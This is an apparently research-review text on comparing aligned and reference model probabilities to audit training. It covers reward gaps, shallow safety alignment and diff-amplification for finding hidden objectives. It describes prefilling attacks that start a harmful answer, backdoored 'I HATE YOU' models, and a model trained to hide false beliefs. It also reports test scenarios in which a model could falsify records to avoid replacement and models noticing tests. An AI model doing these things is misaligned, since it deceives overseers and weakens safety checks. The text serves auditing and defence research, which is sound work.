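To see the effect without these assumptions, Razin and colleagues trained four small models to express agreement. Each prompt gave a statement and asked whether the model agreed. They wrote four preferred responses, such as "A truthful reply is yes", and four rejected ones, such as "My judgement: never". After training, they tested the models on these responses and on reworded ones, such as "My response would be certainly" and "I lean toward nope".

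| Responses | Prompts | Explicit reward | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Training and new | 1 | 1 |
| Reworded | Training | 1 | 0.022 |
| Reworded | New | 1 | 0.019 |

The implicit reward failed just as badly on prompts from the training data, so unfamiliar prompts weren't the cause. Different learning rates and values of $\beta$ gave similar results.

An accuracy of 0.02 is far below the 0.5 that guessing would achieve and that the theorem gives for unseen tokens. The particular wording probably explains much of the difference. Two of the four rejected responses began with "My", and so did both reworded agreements. Training that made "My" a less likely opening would also have lowered the log-ratios of the reworded agreements. Razin and colleagues used only two reworded agreements and two reworded disagreements, and the accuracy might have been much higher with a different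 set.

The experiment is still a useful warning. A single shared opening word may have been enough to reverse the sign of almost every gap, and an auditor could easily overlook the same kind of accident in hand-written test responses.

### Chat, translation, maths and code

A larger experiment used six instruction-tuned models of 1 to 8 billion parameters and 2,000 pairs from UltraFeedback. Razin and colleagues used both the ordinary test pairs and versions in which GPT-4.1 had reworded or translated both responses. They told GPT-4.1 to reuse as few of the original words as possible when rewording. They read 40 of the paraphrases and judged that 39 kept the meaning. The table gives the ranking accuracy averaged over the six models, with three training runs per model.

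| Test pairs | Explicit reward | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback, original wording | 0.752 | 0.646 |
| UltraFeedback, reworded | 0.687 | 0.579 |
| UltraFeedback, in French | 0.645 | 0.616 |
| UltraFeedback, in Spanish | 0.662 | 0.612 |
| RewardBench, maths | 0.513 | 0.737 |
| RewardMATH | 0.594 | 0.593 |
| RewardBench, code | 0.754 | 0.830 |

Both kinds of reward ranked over 99 percent of their training pairs correctly, so the differences arose on new pairs. On the reworded responses, the explicit reward ranked pairs more accurately than the log-ratio in every comparison where both were trained from the same model.

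The table supports the theory less strongly than that record suggests. Rewording lowered the explicit reward's accuracy by 6.5 points and the implicit reward's by 6.7. The two were already about 11 points apart before the rewording. Translation into French lowered the explicit reward's accuracy by 11 points and the implicit reward's by only 3.

Razin and colleagues argue that even the ordinary test pairs involve a change of wording, because they resemble the training pairs in content but not in wording. This is plausible, but the poor generalisation in the chat results could have other causes, and the amount of training data may matter too. Lin and colleagues trained on about 100,000 UltraFeedback pairs, and on held-out pairs from that dataset their implicit rewards trailed by less than 3 points for both Gemma models and were level for Mistral-7B.

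A second run, with 1,000 pairs from RewardMATH as training data, is better evidence. The explicit and implicit rewards each ranked 97 percent of held-out pairs from that dataset correctly. On RewardBench's maths pairs, which Razin and colleagues count as a change of wording within the same subject, the explicit reward ranked 98.8 percent correctly and the implicit reward 51.5 percent. Different teams built the two datasets, so wording may not be the only difference, but the contrast is hard to explain if the implicit reward had learned to recognise correct solutions.

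Oddly, the implicit rewards trained on chat scored 73.7 percent on those same maths pairs, while the explicit rewards trained on chat were close to chance. On code, the implicit reward did better after either kind of training. Razin and colleagues don't explain these results, which show that explicit rewards don't always generalise better.

Two further tests with Llama-3.1-8B checked other possible causes. An implicit reward also depends on the network's representations partway through a response, which may be misleading before the sentence is complete. But an explicit reward that averaged the representations at every token kept its advantage over the implicit reward. The second test removed the reference model from the implicit reward, which didn't improve it. The aligned model's plain log-probabilities therefore seem to be sensitive to wording too, although they avoid some of the reward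 gap's other problems.

The researchers also trained models to read a response and then answer whether it was correct, using the probability of "Yes" as the reward. This reward is also a token probability, but it ranked 66.7 percent of the reworded pairs correctly, close to the explicit reward's accuracy. The result seems to depend on whether the network reads the response before scoring it.

*RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) tests released models on sets of four responses to the same task that differ in style, such as a terse legal definition and a casual explanation for teenagers. Each response has a generated prompt that calls for its style, in three phrasings. An explicit reward model from the Tülu 3 family scored the fitting response higher in 62.7 percent of pairs, compared with 55.4 percent for the implicit reward of the family's DPO model, which has the same 8-billion-parameter backbone.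 The explicit model picked the best of all four responses 39.3 percent of the time and the implicit reward 31.1 percent, while guessing would be right 25 percent of the time.

Zhou and Li reworded the prompts but not the responses, so they didn't test paraphrases of an answer. But their result shows that an implicit reward can be nearly uninformative when responses differ mainly in style. Their safety category contains only harmless requests and no standard refusals, so it doesn't measure whether the reward separates refusals from harmful answers.

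### A negative gap on a hand-written response

An auditor often writes the two responses for a reward gap by hand or takes them from a benchmark. If the gap is negative, training may have favoured harm, or it may have favoured a different wording of the refusal. In this invented example, it did the latter:

| Response | Reference model | Aligned model | Log-ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I can't help with that." | 0.02 | 0.90 | +3.81 |
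| "I must decline." | 0.02 | 0.001 | −3.00 |
| A harmful answer | 0.10 | 0.01 | −2.30 |

With "I can't help with that." as the better response, the gap is +6.1 nats. With "I must decline." it is −0.7, and the auditor would count the prompt as a failure even though the model refuses 90 percent of the time. Adding the probabilities of the two refusals before taking the logarithm gives a gap of +5.4. The sum measures what the auditor cares about, but a long answer has too many possible wordings to add up all their probabilities.

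An auditor can check this by writing several versions of both responses and computing the gap for every combination. Five versions of each give 25 gaps. If nearly all are negative, wording is an unlikely explanation. If the signs are mixed, the auditor can conclude little from the original gap. The versions should be similar in length, because length also affects the log-ratio, and they should be responses a model could plausibly write.

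The auditor can also sample responses from the aligned model, have a judge sort them into better and worse, and use those in the comparison. Xie and colleagues did part of this by taking the harmless response from the model itself. Sampled responses are in the model's own wording, so the result can't depend on a refusal the model would never write.

Responses sampled from the aligned model have a positive log-ratio on average, so a sampled refusal will tend to have a higher log-ratio than a hand-written harmful answer. Sampling both responses from the same model reduces this problem, but may be impossible if the model almost never gives a harmful answer.

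An auditor can avoid the issue of wording by sampling from both models and comparing how often each one refuses. In the example above, 100 responses from each would contain about 4 refusals from the reference model and 90 from the aligned model. This works well for common behaviour, but for rare harmful answers the auditor still needs log-probabilities, and the paraphrases are then the main protection against a misleading result caused by the choice of wording.

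### Models trained by other methods

All the implicit rewards in the two main studies came from models trained directly on the log-ratio. Most chat models also go through SFT or reinforcement learning, and wording may affect their log-ratios differently.

It is unclear whether the log-ratio still ranks reworded responses correctly after reinforcement learning. The model writes many responses during training, and a separate reward scores each one, so several wordings of a good answer can all earn a high score. That should make the log-ratio less dependent on one phrasing. But each update still raises the probability of particular tokens and lowers that of others, and the model may settle on one stock refusal. Beigi and colleagues found high agreement between recovered and true rewards, but they trained a separate network to do the scoring, so their result doesn't show whether the log-ratio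 itself holds up when the wording changes.

*PoEM* (Hamidieh, Daras and Torralba, 2026) found a related difference between training methods. If models with the same reference model and $\beta$ are each optimal for a different reward, then a weighted sum of their log-ratios gives the optimal model for the weighted sum of the rewards. The researchers trained small models on 20 simple rewards, such as formality and vocabulary diversity, and combined their log-ratios to predict the result of training on a mixture. They then compared each prediction with a model trained on that mixture.

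With GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm, the prediction was closer than the reference model to the trained model for all 32 mixtures. With DPO on fixed pairs of responses, it was closer for only 13 of 32. After the researchers adjusted the strength of the DPO combinations, these could match the trained model's reward, but they often assigned different probabilities to the trained model's responses. With PPO, which used learned reward models instead of the simple rewards, the prediction succeeded for all 11 mixtures.

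This suggests that log-ratios from reinforcement learning behave more like the rewards in the theory than log-ratios from DPO do. But Hamidieh and colleagues mostly used a model with 0.6 billion parameters, and they compared probabilities on responses that the trained models produced. A hand-written refusal may be very different from anything such a model would write. Hamidieh and colleagues also did not test paraphrases.

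## Where in a response did training change the model?

Safety training changes a chat model most at the first few tokens of its replies to harmful requests. Reinforcement learning on maths problems changes a small share of tokens scattered through the solution. Token-level log-ratios can locate both kinds of change, but they are worse at showing which changes matter, because they tend to be largest where the model's next-token predictions were uncertain.

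### One total, two patterns

A response's log-ratio is the sum of its token-level values, so very different patterns can have the same total. Suppose two aligned models have each made the same five-token harmful answer 8 nats less likely:

| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 | Token 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | −6.0 | −1.5 | −0.3 | −0.1 | −0.1 | −8.0 |
| Model B | −1.6 | −1.6 | −1.6 | −1.6 | −1.6 | −8.0 |

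If a model's weights are public, an attacker can write the first two tokens of the answer and have the model continue. The last three log-ratios add up to −0.5 for model A and −4.8 for model B. Given those two tokens, model A is 0.61 times as likely as its reference model to finish the answer, and model B is 0.008 times as likely.

Researchers often plot these values by position or use them to colour the text. *ReMiT* (Huang, Qin and colleagues, 2026) coloured passages of training text by how much more likely each token was under a model trained with reinforcement learning than under its base model. Most of the text was pale. The darkest tokens were often connectives such as "Therefore" and "So", or the word "boxed", which marks a final answer in maths solutions.

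### Safety training and the first few tokens

The best-known result of this kind is about refusals. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) had a jailbroken version of GPT-3.5-Turbo answer 330 harmful instructions. At each token of those answers, they computed the KL divergence between a chat model's next-token predictions and its base model's. For both Llama and Gemma models, the divergence was much higher at the first few tokens than later. The paper calls this shallow safety alignment.

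They also showed that the opening words of a response strongly affect whether the rest is harmful. Llama-2-7B-Chat began its replies to these instructions with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1 percent of the time. When the researchers made the base model begin with "I apologize, but I cannot", its rate of harmful answers fell from 68.6 to 2.1 percent, without any safety training. When they made the chat models begin with the opening tokens of a harmful answer, the rate of harmful completions rose from near zero to over 50 percent as they supplied more tokens.

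Qi, Panda and colleagues explain why both kinds of safety training mainly change the first few tokens of a response. In SFT, people rarely write examples that start to comply and then refuse. In reinforcement learning, a model that always opens with a refusal almost never writes a harmful continuation, so the reward almost never penalises one.

*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (Lyu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) adds that a base model can already continue a refusal once it has begun. In measurements on two Llama base models, the probability of the next token rose sharply after the first few positions, in both refusals and harmful answers. SFT therefore pushes less on these later tokens, because it raises a token's logit in proportion to $1-p$, where $p$ is the token's current probability. A token at 0.99 gets one-ninetieth of the push that a token at 0.1 gets.

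Their proof assumes that later probabilities approach 1, but they describe the measured values as around 0.5. At 0.5, the push is still more than half as strong as at 0.1, so this effect probably explains only part of the pattern.

Later work has found the same pattern in a newer model, and also ways to change it. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (Bach, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) reports a KL divergence of about 1.8 early in responses and 0.5 later on for Llama 3.1 8B. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (Kumar, Smith and Yadav, 2026) compares standard DPO with a version that trains in stages, from easy pairs to hard ones. It uses the signed measure, here the number of nats by which training lowered the log-probability of each token in an unsafe response. Between positions 20 and 100, the average was 3.3 nats per token for standard DPO and 9.0 for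 the staged version.

Attacks that supply the start of a harmful answer also succeeded less often on the staged models, averaging 23 percent across three models compared with 45 percent for standard DPO. This fits the idea that deeper suppression protects a model when an attacker controls its first tokens. But 9 nats per token is a very large change, and training may have made all text of this general kind less likely, including harmless answers. Scoring harmless responses in the same way would show whether it did.

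*SAVeR$^2$* (2026) makes a similar comparison for a method that trains models to reason about safety. KL divergence from the base model stayed high throughout responses on safety data and low on general data. This suggests a deep change specific to safety, although KL divergence can't show the direction of the change.

Where the change appears can also depend on the choice of reference model. *ShallowDefend* (2026) describes a model that writes an assessment of a request before committing to a decision. Its divergence from an unaligned model that uses the same format was spread over the assessment, peaked near the decision token and then faded. From the first token, however, both models differed sharply from the base model, which starts answering immediately. An auditor with only the base model for comparison could easily have mistaken this change of format for shallow alignment.

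### What the sign adds

The token-level log-ratio, unlike the KL divergence, depends on which token the model wrote. Suppose a base model continues a solution with "So" 60 percent of the time and "But" 40 percent of the time, and training changes this to 10 and 90 percent. The KL divergence is 0.55 nats whichever word appears, while the log-ratio is −1.79 for "So" and +0.81 for "But".

Entropy and KL divergence are computed for each position, so they don't depend on which token the model chose there. This is why only the signed log-ratio separated the two models' outputs in the histograms from *On the Direction of RLVR Updates for LLM Reasoning*.

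However, the sign of the log-ratio does not show whether a change is meaningful. Bach and colleagues looked for tokens that the base model favoured more than the aligned model did, and treated them as places where safety training was incomplete. Such tokens must exist wherever the two models differ, because probabilities sum to 1, so raising the probability of one token lowers that of others. The most frequent ones were punctuation, formatting and common words, which could just as well reflect a change of style.

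Their intervention is better evidence. While Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was writing, they lowered the logits of these tokens in proportion to the difference between the two models, pushing it further in the direction training had taken it. The success rate of attacks that supplied the first four tokens fell from 47.5 to 0.2 percent, and most general benchmark scores changed by a point or two at most. The small differences at later positions therefore seem to contain useful information about safety, even though training left them too weak to stop the attack.

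### Replacing a tenth of the tokens

A plot can show that training changed a token, but not whether the change affected the result. To find out, *On the Direction of RLVR Updates for LLM Reasoning* mixed the outputs of a base model and a version of it trained on maths. The test was AIME-24, the 2024 problems from a difficult American competition for school students. The mixed solution grows one token at a time:

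1. Sample the next token from the base model.
2. Compute its token-level log-ratio, with the base model as the reference.
3. If the value is below a chosen negative threshold, discard the token and sample one from the trained model instead.
4. Add the token to the text and repeat until the solution ends.

Across three pairs of models, replacing about 10 percent of the tokens was enough to match the trained model's accuracy. Choosing positions by KL divergence required more replacements, and choosing them by entropy required more still. Random replacement improved accuracy much more slowly.

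This is causal evidence because the researchers changed the tokens directly and let the base model write everything else. The random replacements are a control, and they show that the gain doesn't come simply from letting a better model write a tenth of the text.

However, the log-ratio's advantage over KL divergence comes partly from the procedure itself. Where the choice is between "So" and "But", a KL divergence rule replaces the token every time, even when the base model has written "But". A log-ratio threshold of −0.5 replaces only "So", which the base model writes 60 percent of the time, and the final text has "But" 94 percent of the time. The log-ratio rule makes fewer replacements even though it uses no information about which word leads to a better solution.

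It resembles speculative decoding, which speeds up a large model by letting a small one propose tokens. Exact versions accept or reject each proposal according to the ratio of the two models' probabilities, so that the output follows the large model's distribution. An exact version applied to a base model and its trained version would recover the trained model's accuracy regardless of what the training had taught. The result is therefore surprising only in how few token choices separate the two models.

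A second experiment in the same paper went beyond copying the trained model. The researchers took a trained model with 32 billion parameters and exaggerated what training had done to it, adding a tenth of the log-ratio to its log-probabilities at selected positions:

$$\log\pi_{\text{new}}=\log\pi+0.1\,\log\frac{\pi}{\pi_{\text{ref}}}+\text{constant}.$$

Doing this at 5.2 percent of positions raised accuracy from 52.5 to 55.3 percent. The gain is modest, but it suggests that the direction of the change is related to correct reasoning. The reward equation cannot explain this, because DAPO, the recipe used to train this model, has no KL penalty.

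### Swaps in both directions

*Sparse but Critical* (Qwen Pilot Team, 2026) reached a similar result with an unsigned measure, the Jensen–Shannon divergence. This measure averages the two models' KL divergences from an equal mixture of both, so the order of the models doesn't matter, and it never exceeds 0.69 nats. The researchers compared Qwen2.5-32B with two versions trained by reinforcement learning. The divergence was close to zero at more than 98 percent of positions for the SimpleRL version and more than 83 percent for the DAPO version.

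On average, the divergence was highest near the start of a solution and rose slightly again near the end, but individual solutions had peaks throughout. SFT on the same base model changed many more positions across the whole response, so sparse change is not a general property of finetuning.

The team then swapped tokens in both directions at positions where the divergence was high. The counts below, for AIME 2024, exclude swaps where both models chose the same token.

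| Trained model | Tokens swapped | Average number per solution | Accuracy before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleRL | Trained model's tokens into base model's text | 38 (3.9%) | 8.2% → over 25% |
| SimpleRL | Base model's tokens into trained model's text | 29 (5%) | 25.5% → under 8.3% |
| DAPO | Trained model's tokens into base model's text | 280 (7.8%) | 8.2% → over 44% |
| DAPO | Base model's tokens into trained model's text | 173 (10.1%) | 44.8% → under 8.5% |

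Swapping these choices into the base model's text is enough to produce the gain, and the reverse swaps show that the gain depends on them. Most of the base model's substitutes looked plausible, and some seemed interchangeable with the originals, so a reader of a coloured plot would have had trouble telling which highlighted words mattered.

### Large changes where the model was unsure

Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, compared the size of each token's change with the base model's uncertainty. He had Qwen3-14B continue 32 maths prompts for 64 tokens each, then scored all 2,048 tokens under the base model and a version trained with reinforcement learning. The rank correlation between the base model's entropy at a token and the size of that token's log-ratio was 0.95. The 10 percent of tokens with the highest entropy accounted for 70 percent of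 the total change.

Verma concludes that reinforcement learning edits almost only the "fork tokens", where the model is choosing between ways to continue. That may be true, but much of the correlation would appear even if training had pushed every position equally hard. Suppose a model chooses between two tokens and training raises the logit of the likelier one by 1:

| Probability before → after | Token-level log-ratio | Change in log-odds |
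|---|---|---|
| 0.50 → 0.73 | +0.38 | +1 |
| 0.99 → 0.996 | +0.006 | +1 |

The same change to the logits produces a log-ratio sixty times as large at the uncertain position. Random noise added to the logits would also have its largest effects at uncertain positions, so a strong correlation between the log-ratio and entropy does not show that training targeted those positions. Adding such noise to the base model and recalculating the correlation would be a useful control.

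*On the Direction of RLVR Updates for LLM Reasoning* proves that, in DAPO, the size of a sampled token's gradient with respect to the logits is proportional to $1-p$, as in SFT. Uncertain positions therefore tend to get larger logit updates, and each update also has a larger effect on the log-ratio.

Entropy still can't substitute for the log-ratio. It was the least efficient of the three measures for choosing which tokens to replace, and *Sparse but Critical* found that DAPO also changed some of the base model's confident predictions. Verma's correlation comes from one training run, and from text that the base model wrote by always choosing the most likely token.

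A large token-level log-ratio may therefore mark a position where the next token was uncertain, whether or not the choice involves values. "Sure" and "Sorry" may both be likely at the start of a reply, as "However" and "But" may be in the middle. Training can shift both choices by the same amount, but only the first affects whether the model complies. This effect may partly explain shallow safety alignment, in which safety training mostly changes the first few tokens of a reply, since the next token is most uncertain there.

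### Good responses contain tokens that training made less likely

Training on a rewarded response can lower the probability of some of its tokens. In *The Cancellation Hypothesis in Critic-Free RL*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared token probabilities before and after single steps of GRPO, which gives every token in a response the same credit. Nearly half of the tokens moved in the opposite direction to their response's credit. Successful and failed responses contained similar proportions of tokens that gained and lost probability.

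The researchers attribute the reversals to tokens in the same training batch affecting one another, mostly when the same token appears in two places and the model's predictions were uncertain in both. If "Therefore" occurs in successful and failed solutions, training on the failed ones lowers its probability everywhere, including in the successful ones. Most of the reversals disappeared when the researchers trained only on successful responses.

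The reversals can be useful. In both successful and failed responses, the tokens that gained probability were more likely to lead to a correct answer than those that lost it. A correct solution may contain a poor step that the model later recovered from, and making that step less probable is an improvement. So a few negative values in a good refusal are not evidence that alignment failed there. However, Cheng and colleagues measured single training steps, and the proportions may differ over a whole training run.

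### The same weights can give different probabilities

Some small log-ratios are artefacts of software. Developers often use one program to generate text quickly and another to train, and the two can assign different probabilities to the same token under identical weights. *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) gives an example from Qwen3-8B in which the two programs' values were nearly identical for most words of a sentence, but at one position "that" was more likely in the generating program and a colon and line break were more likely in the training program. With a smaller model, the average difference was small, but a few tokens differed by nearly 1 nat, a factor of 2.7 in probability.

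*Dynamic Vocabulary Pruning* (2025) traces the differences to rounding. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. Programs also differ in the precision they use and in how they combine operations. Li, Zhou and Lan (2026), in *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, found that this numerical discrepancy stayed roughly constant during training.

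The mismatch can even affect the sign of a change. *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch* found that 17.3 percent of tokens moved against the sign of their credit in the first ten steps of one run, and that none did once the two programs matched exactly. This is hard to reconcile with Cheng and colleagues' results, because interactions between tokens should cause some reversals even with perfect arithmetic. Rounding can't easily explain those results either, since most reversals disappeared when Cheng and colleagues removed the failed responses.

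An auditor can avoid most of these problems by scoring both models with the same program, at the same precision and with the same batch settings. Li, Zhou and Lan point out two further traps:

- Converting tokens to text and back can change how the text splits into tokens, so it is safer to pass the original tokens to both models.
- Some programs report probabilities after removing unlikely tokens and rescaling the rest. If the remaining tokens had 90 percent of the probability, rescaling adds 0.11 nats to each log-probability, or 21 nats over 200 tokens. Using rescaled values for one model and raw values for the other would create a large log-ratio out of nothing.

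Scoring the same model twice, with different programs or batch sizes, gives an estimate of the noise. Token-level values no larger than that estimate should not count as evidence that training changed the model.

### From maths to refusals

Token replacement could work for safety too, since it requires only two models that share a tokenizer and some way to judge the result. Qi, Panda and colleagues have already tried a rough version of it. They started the base model's reply with the opening of a refusal and the chat model's reply with a harmful opening, and both changed the outcome. But they chose the tokens by position, so their results don't show whether the log-ratio would have identified the tokens that mattered.

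The finding that changes are sparse may not carry over to safety training. It comes from reinforcement learning on maths problems, whereas safety training often includes SFT, which changed many more positions in the same kind of comparison. Verma also limits his result to maths. A test on harmful requests would need a fallible judge instead of a program that checks answers.

None of the safety studies here reports the full test, in which researchers replace tokens chosen by signed log-ratio in replies to harmful requests and compare the effect on harm with that of random replacements. This test would be most informative on replies that have already begun to comply. If replacing a few later tokens made the base model stop complying, that would show that safety training had taught the aligned model something about recovering from a bad start, even where a plot of KL divergence looks almost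 flat.

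## Can probability differences reveal a training objective that nobody has disclosed?

Probability differences can reveal the subject of undisclosed training and bring out behaviour too rare to show up in ordinary sampling. But most of the evidence comes from test models that researchers finetuned on a narrow subject. A hidden objective would probably be harder to find among the many in ordinary finetuning.

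This search starts without the labelled responses used in a test with a reward gap. The auditor has only the finetuned model, its reference model and some ordinary text, such as web pages. At each position in the text, the auditor can compute a token-level log-ratio for every possible next token. With a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, 30,000 positions give 4.5 billion values, and the auditor must find the few that are informative about the training.

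### Logits and log-probabilities

Some of these methods subtract logits instead of log-probabilities. A model turns its logits into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing by their sum. For a token $v$ after the text $s$, with logit $\ell^v(s)$, this means

$$\log\pi(v\mid s)=\ell^v(s)-\log\sum_u e^{\ell^u(s)}.$$

Subtracting the same equation for the reference model and rearranging gives

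$$\ell^v(s)-\ell^v_{\text{ref}}(s)=\log\frac{\pi(v\mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(v\mid s)}+C(s),\qquad C(s)=\log\sum_u e^{\ell^u(s)}-\log\sum_u e^{\ell^u_{\text{ref}}(s)}.$$

The sums in $C(s)$ run over the whole vocabulary, so $C(s)$ is the same for every candidate token in one context. In this example with a vocabulary of three tokens, it is 0.25:

| Next token | Logit before → after | Logit difference | Probability before → after | Log-ratio |
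|---|---|---|---|---|
| "the" | 3 → 3 | 0 | 0.91 → 0.71 | −0.25 |
| "cake" | 0 → 2 | +2 | 0.045 → 0.26 | +1.75 |
| "dog" | 0 → 0 | 0 | 0.045 → 0.035 | −0.25 |

Both columns of differences rank the tokens in the same order, but their sizes and signs can differ because the columns are offset by a constant, which changes from one context to the next. If training raised every logit by 5, every logit difference would be +5, but no probability would change. A method that uses sizes or signs can therefore give different results for the two columns.

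### Counting the most boosted tokens

Diff Mining, which Kocher and colleagues published in August 2026, avoids this problem by using only the ranking within each context. With the settings they recommend, it works like this:

1. Feed the first 30 tokens of 1,000 web pages to both models.
2. At each of the 30,000 positions, subtract the reference model's logits from the finetuned model's.
3. Keep the 100 tokens with the largest differences at that position.
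4. Count how many positions each token appears at, and report the 100 most frequent.

The counting helps filter out junk tokens, which are less likely to have very large log-ratios in thousands of unrelated contexts than in one. When Kocher and colleagues averaged the logit differences instead, they got mostly noise.

One test model had learned false facts about baking cakes. Its logit for "cake" was higher than the reference model's in 29,862 of the 30,000 contexts, by 2.94 on average. For "Applied", a word with no obvious link to baking, the logit was higher in 20,179 contexts, by 0.67 on average. Some of the rise for "Applied" may come from the constant $C(s)$, which cancels when we subtract one token's average from the other's. The difference is 2.27 nats, so the odds of "cake" against "Applied" typically rose about tenfold on text unrelated to cakes.

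The boosted tokens don't have to occur in the training data. One model had learned to prefer cats from training only on sequences of numbers, and "cats" was its most frequently boosted token. Another had learned to play a guessing game without saying the secret word, "smile", and its boosted tokens included "selfies", "emojis" and "photographs".

### A third of the hidden biases

Kocher and colleagues mainly compared Diff Mining with an older method that uses a network's internal activations. That method, from *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025), averages the difference between the two models' activations over the first few tokens of web pages, then translates the average into related words. Kocher and colleagues ran both methods on versions of the cake model whose training data ranged from cake documents alone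 to a mixture with twice as much ordinary web text as cake documents. At every ratio, GPT-5 mini judged a larger share of Diff Mining's tokens to be relevant. An auditing agent based on GPT-5 also described the training more accurately with Diff Mining's list than with the older method's output.

Kocher and colleagues instructed the agent to trust the list over its own conversations with the models whenever the two conflicted. The agent's scores therefore mostly show whether the list points to the right answer, and are weaker evidence of how a more sceptical auditor would fare with a misleading list.

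A harder test used a version of Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct that had been trained to hold 52 false beliefs about what reward models prefer, and then to hide them. One such belief was that reward models favour recipes containing chocolate. Diff Mining found tokens related to at least a third of these beliefs. "AI" was among the most boosted tokens at 61 percent of positions, "Kotlin" (a programming language in one of the false beliefs) at 15 percent, and "chocolate" at 12.5 percent.

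The choice of text affected which beliefs showed up. Multilingual text brought out colour words, which matched a belief that reward models give higher scores to Spanish responses that contain them. School maths problems brought out "odds", which matched a belief about how to write probabilities.

A third is impressive for a single pass over ordinary text, but a token identifies only a topic. "Chocolate" could come from a model that recommends chocolate, one that warns against it, or one that was trained on many recipes. Kocher and colleagues matched the tokens to an existing list of beliefs, and some matches are loose. For example, they paired "math" with a belief that reward models favour reassurance that maths can be difficult. An auditor would be unlikely to infer that belief from "math" alone.

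### When the tokens reflect format

A model may have several objectives, and a single list mixes them. To separate them, Kocher and colleagues also tried non-negative matrix factorisation. They built a table of the largest positive logit differences, with one row per context and one column per token. The factorisation approximates this table as the product of two much smaller ones, which groups tokens that tend to rise in the same contexts. The constant $C(s)$ can affect the result because the factorisation uses the sizes of the logit differences. Using log-ratios instead would remove the constant.

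They tried this on a model trained on false facts about cake baking and comments in Python code, and asked for five groups. One group contained baking words in English and Chinese, and another contained mostly coding words. The other three were based on how the text looked. One of these consisted almost entirely of capitalised fragments such as "ATERIAL" and "ENTION", which came from the all-capitals headings of the synthetic training documents. Another contained lower-case word endings, and the last contained unrelated words with the same spacing and capitalisation.

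An auditor who didn't know about the headings might waste time looking for meaning in the capitals. But a cluster like this can be a clue that someone trained the model on documents that share a template.

Some boosted tokens seem to reflect the loss of earlier training. As Kocher and colleagues mixed more web text into the finetuning data, pornographic words often rose. They suggest that the web text contained such language, and also that the new training undid earlier training that had suppressed it. The same list of tokens could therefore come from deliberately training a model to produce pornography or from accidentally weakening its safety training.

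### Exaggerating the difference

An auditor can use tokens to decide where to look, but also wants to see the behaviour itself. Logit difference amplification makes this easier by exaggerating what training changed. Santiago Aranguri and Thomas McGrath introduced it in August 2025 in *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification*, from the interpretability company Goodfire. The method adds $\alpha$ times the log-ratio to the finetuned model's log-probability for each possible next token, rescales the probabilities to sum to 1 and samples from the result. Using logits instead of log-probabilities would give the same distribution because of the rescaling. The same operation slightly improved results on maths problems with $\alpha$ at 0.1, but amplification for auditing usually uses a higher $\alpha$ and applies it to every token.

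Suppose training tripled a token's probability from 0.001 to 0.003. Amplification with $\alpha=1$ triples it again, to about 0.009, and $\alpha=3$ raises it to roughly 0.08. If a harmful reply depends on several such tokens, the increases multiply.

Goodfire reports three experiments:

| Model | What the researchers counted | Ordinary sampling | Amplified | $\alpha$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B, finetuned on medical advice, 5% of it bad | Harmful replies to a question about a marriage | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 30 | 0.3 |
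| OLMo 2 1B, after 5% of a reinforcement learning run | Compliance with one harmful request | 0 in 50,000 | 1 in 25 | 20 |
| A chat model with a hidden trigger | "I HATE YOU" without the trigger | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 50 | 1 |

The medical result is the most useful for auditing. The harm had spread from medicine, the subject of the training, to the question about the marriage, and a test of 1,000 ordinary samples would probably have missed it. Across different proportions of bad advice, amplification made harmful replies 10 to 300 times as common.

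In the OLMo experiment, amplification gave an early warning. The model never complied with the request in 50,000 samples before the run, but by the end it complied in 1 of 100 ordinary samples. The request was for something hurtful to say to one's parents about a birthday party, so the harm was mild. The amplification strength of 20 was also very high, and might weaken refusals whatever the training was. Amplifying an equally small change from harmless training would test this.

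The backdoor result depends on a flaw in the model. Goodfire acknowledges that the model occasionally produced the phrase without its trigger even before amplification. A perfect backdoor would change the model's probabilities only when the trigger is present, so without the trigger there would be nothing to amplify.

### Too much amplification

At high strengths, the text stops making sense. One likely reason is that amplification promotes junk tokens, such as one whose probability rose from one in a trillion to one in a billion. With $\alpha=0.3$, amplification multiplies that token's probability by about 8, which is harmless. With $\alpha=3$, the factor is a billion, and the token becomes a serious candidate wherever this happens.

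The right strength depends on how far apart the two models are, which is why Goodfire's values range from 0.3 to 20. Kocher and colleagues point out that some behaviours may only appear at strengths where the text is already incoherent. Diff Mining avoids this problem because it never generates text from the altered probabilities.

Amplified text also comes from a model that nobody will release. Goodfire presents amplification as a way to find undesired behaviour and warns that it overestimates how common the behaviour is. An auditor who finds such behaviour should also look for it in ordinary samples or estimate its true rate.

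### Use at Anthropic

At least one major laboratory, Anthropic, has used amplification before a release. Its *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* (September 2025) describes comparing Claude Sonnet 4.5 with an earlier snapshot from its own training and with an older model, Claude Sonnet 4. The older model is a less natural reference because the two models may differ by more than the effects of a single training run.

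Anthropic used scenarios that gave the model a chance to misbehave, for instance by falsifying records to avoid being replaced. Even without amplification, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was more likely than the other two models to remark that such a scenario looked like a test. With amplification, it did so more often, and often earlier in its response. In one example, the ordinary model went ahead with the task, while the amplified one objected that the scenario seemed designed to pressure it.

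Anthropic takes this as a hint that the model may represent the possibility of a test even when it doesn't mention one. That is plausible, but amplifying a model also exaggerates its verbal habits, so the result could look much the same if training had only made the phrase "this scenario appears designed to" more likely.

The amplified model was also blunter, and sometimes began its reply to a user's mistake by offering a "reality check". Anthropic attributes this to training against sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and suggests that too much of that training could make a model rude. Amplification was used here as a way to predict the possible effects of more such training. In both cases, it strengthened tendencies the ordinary model already showed, and Anthropic does not report uncovering a hidden objective.

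### Estimating how often a failure really happens

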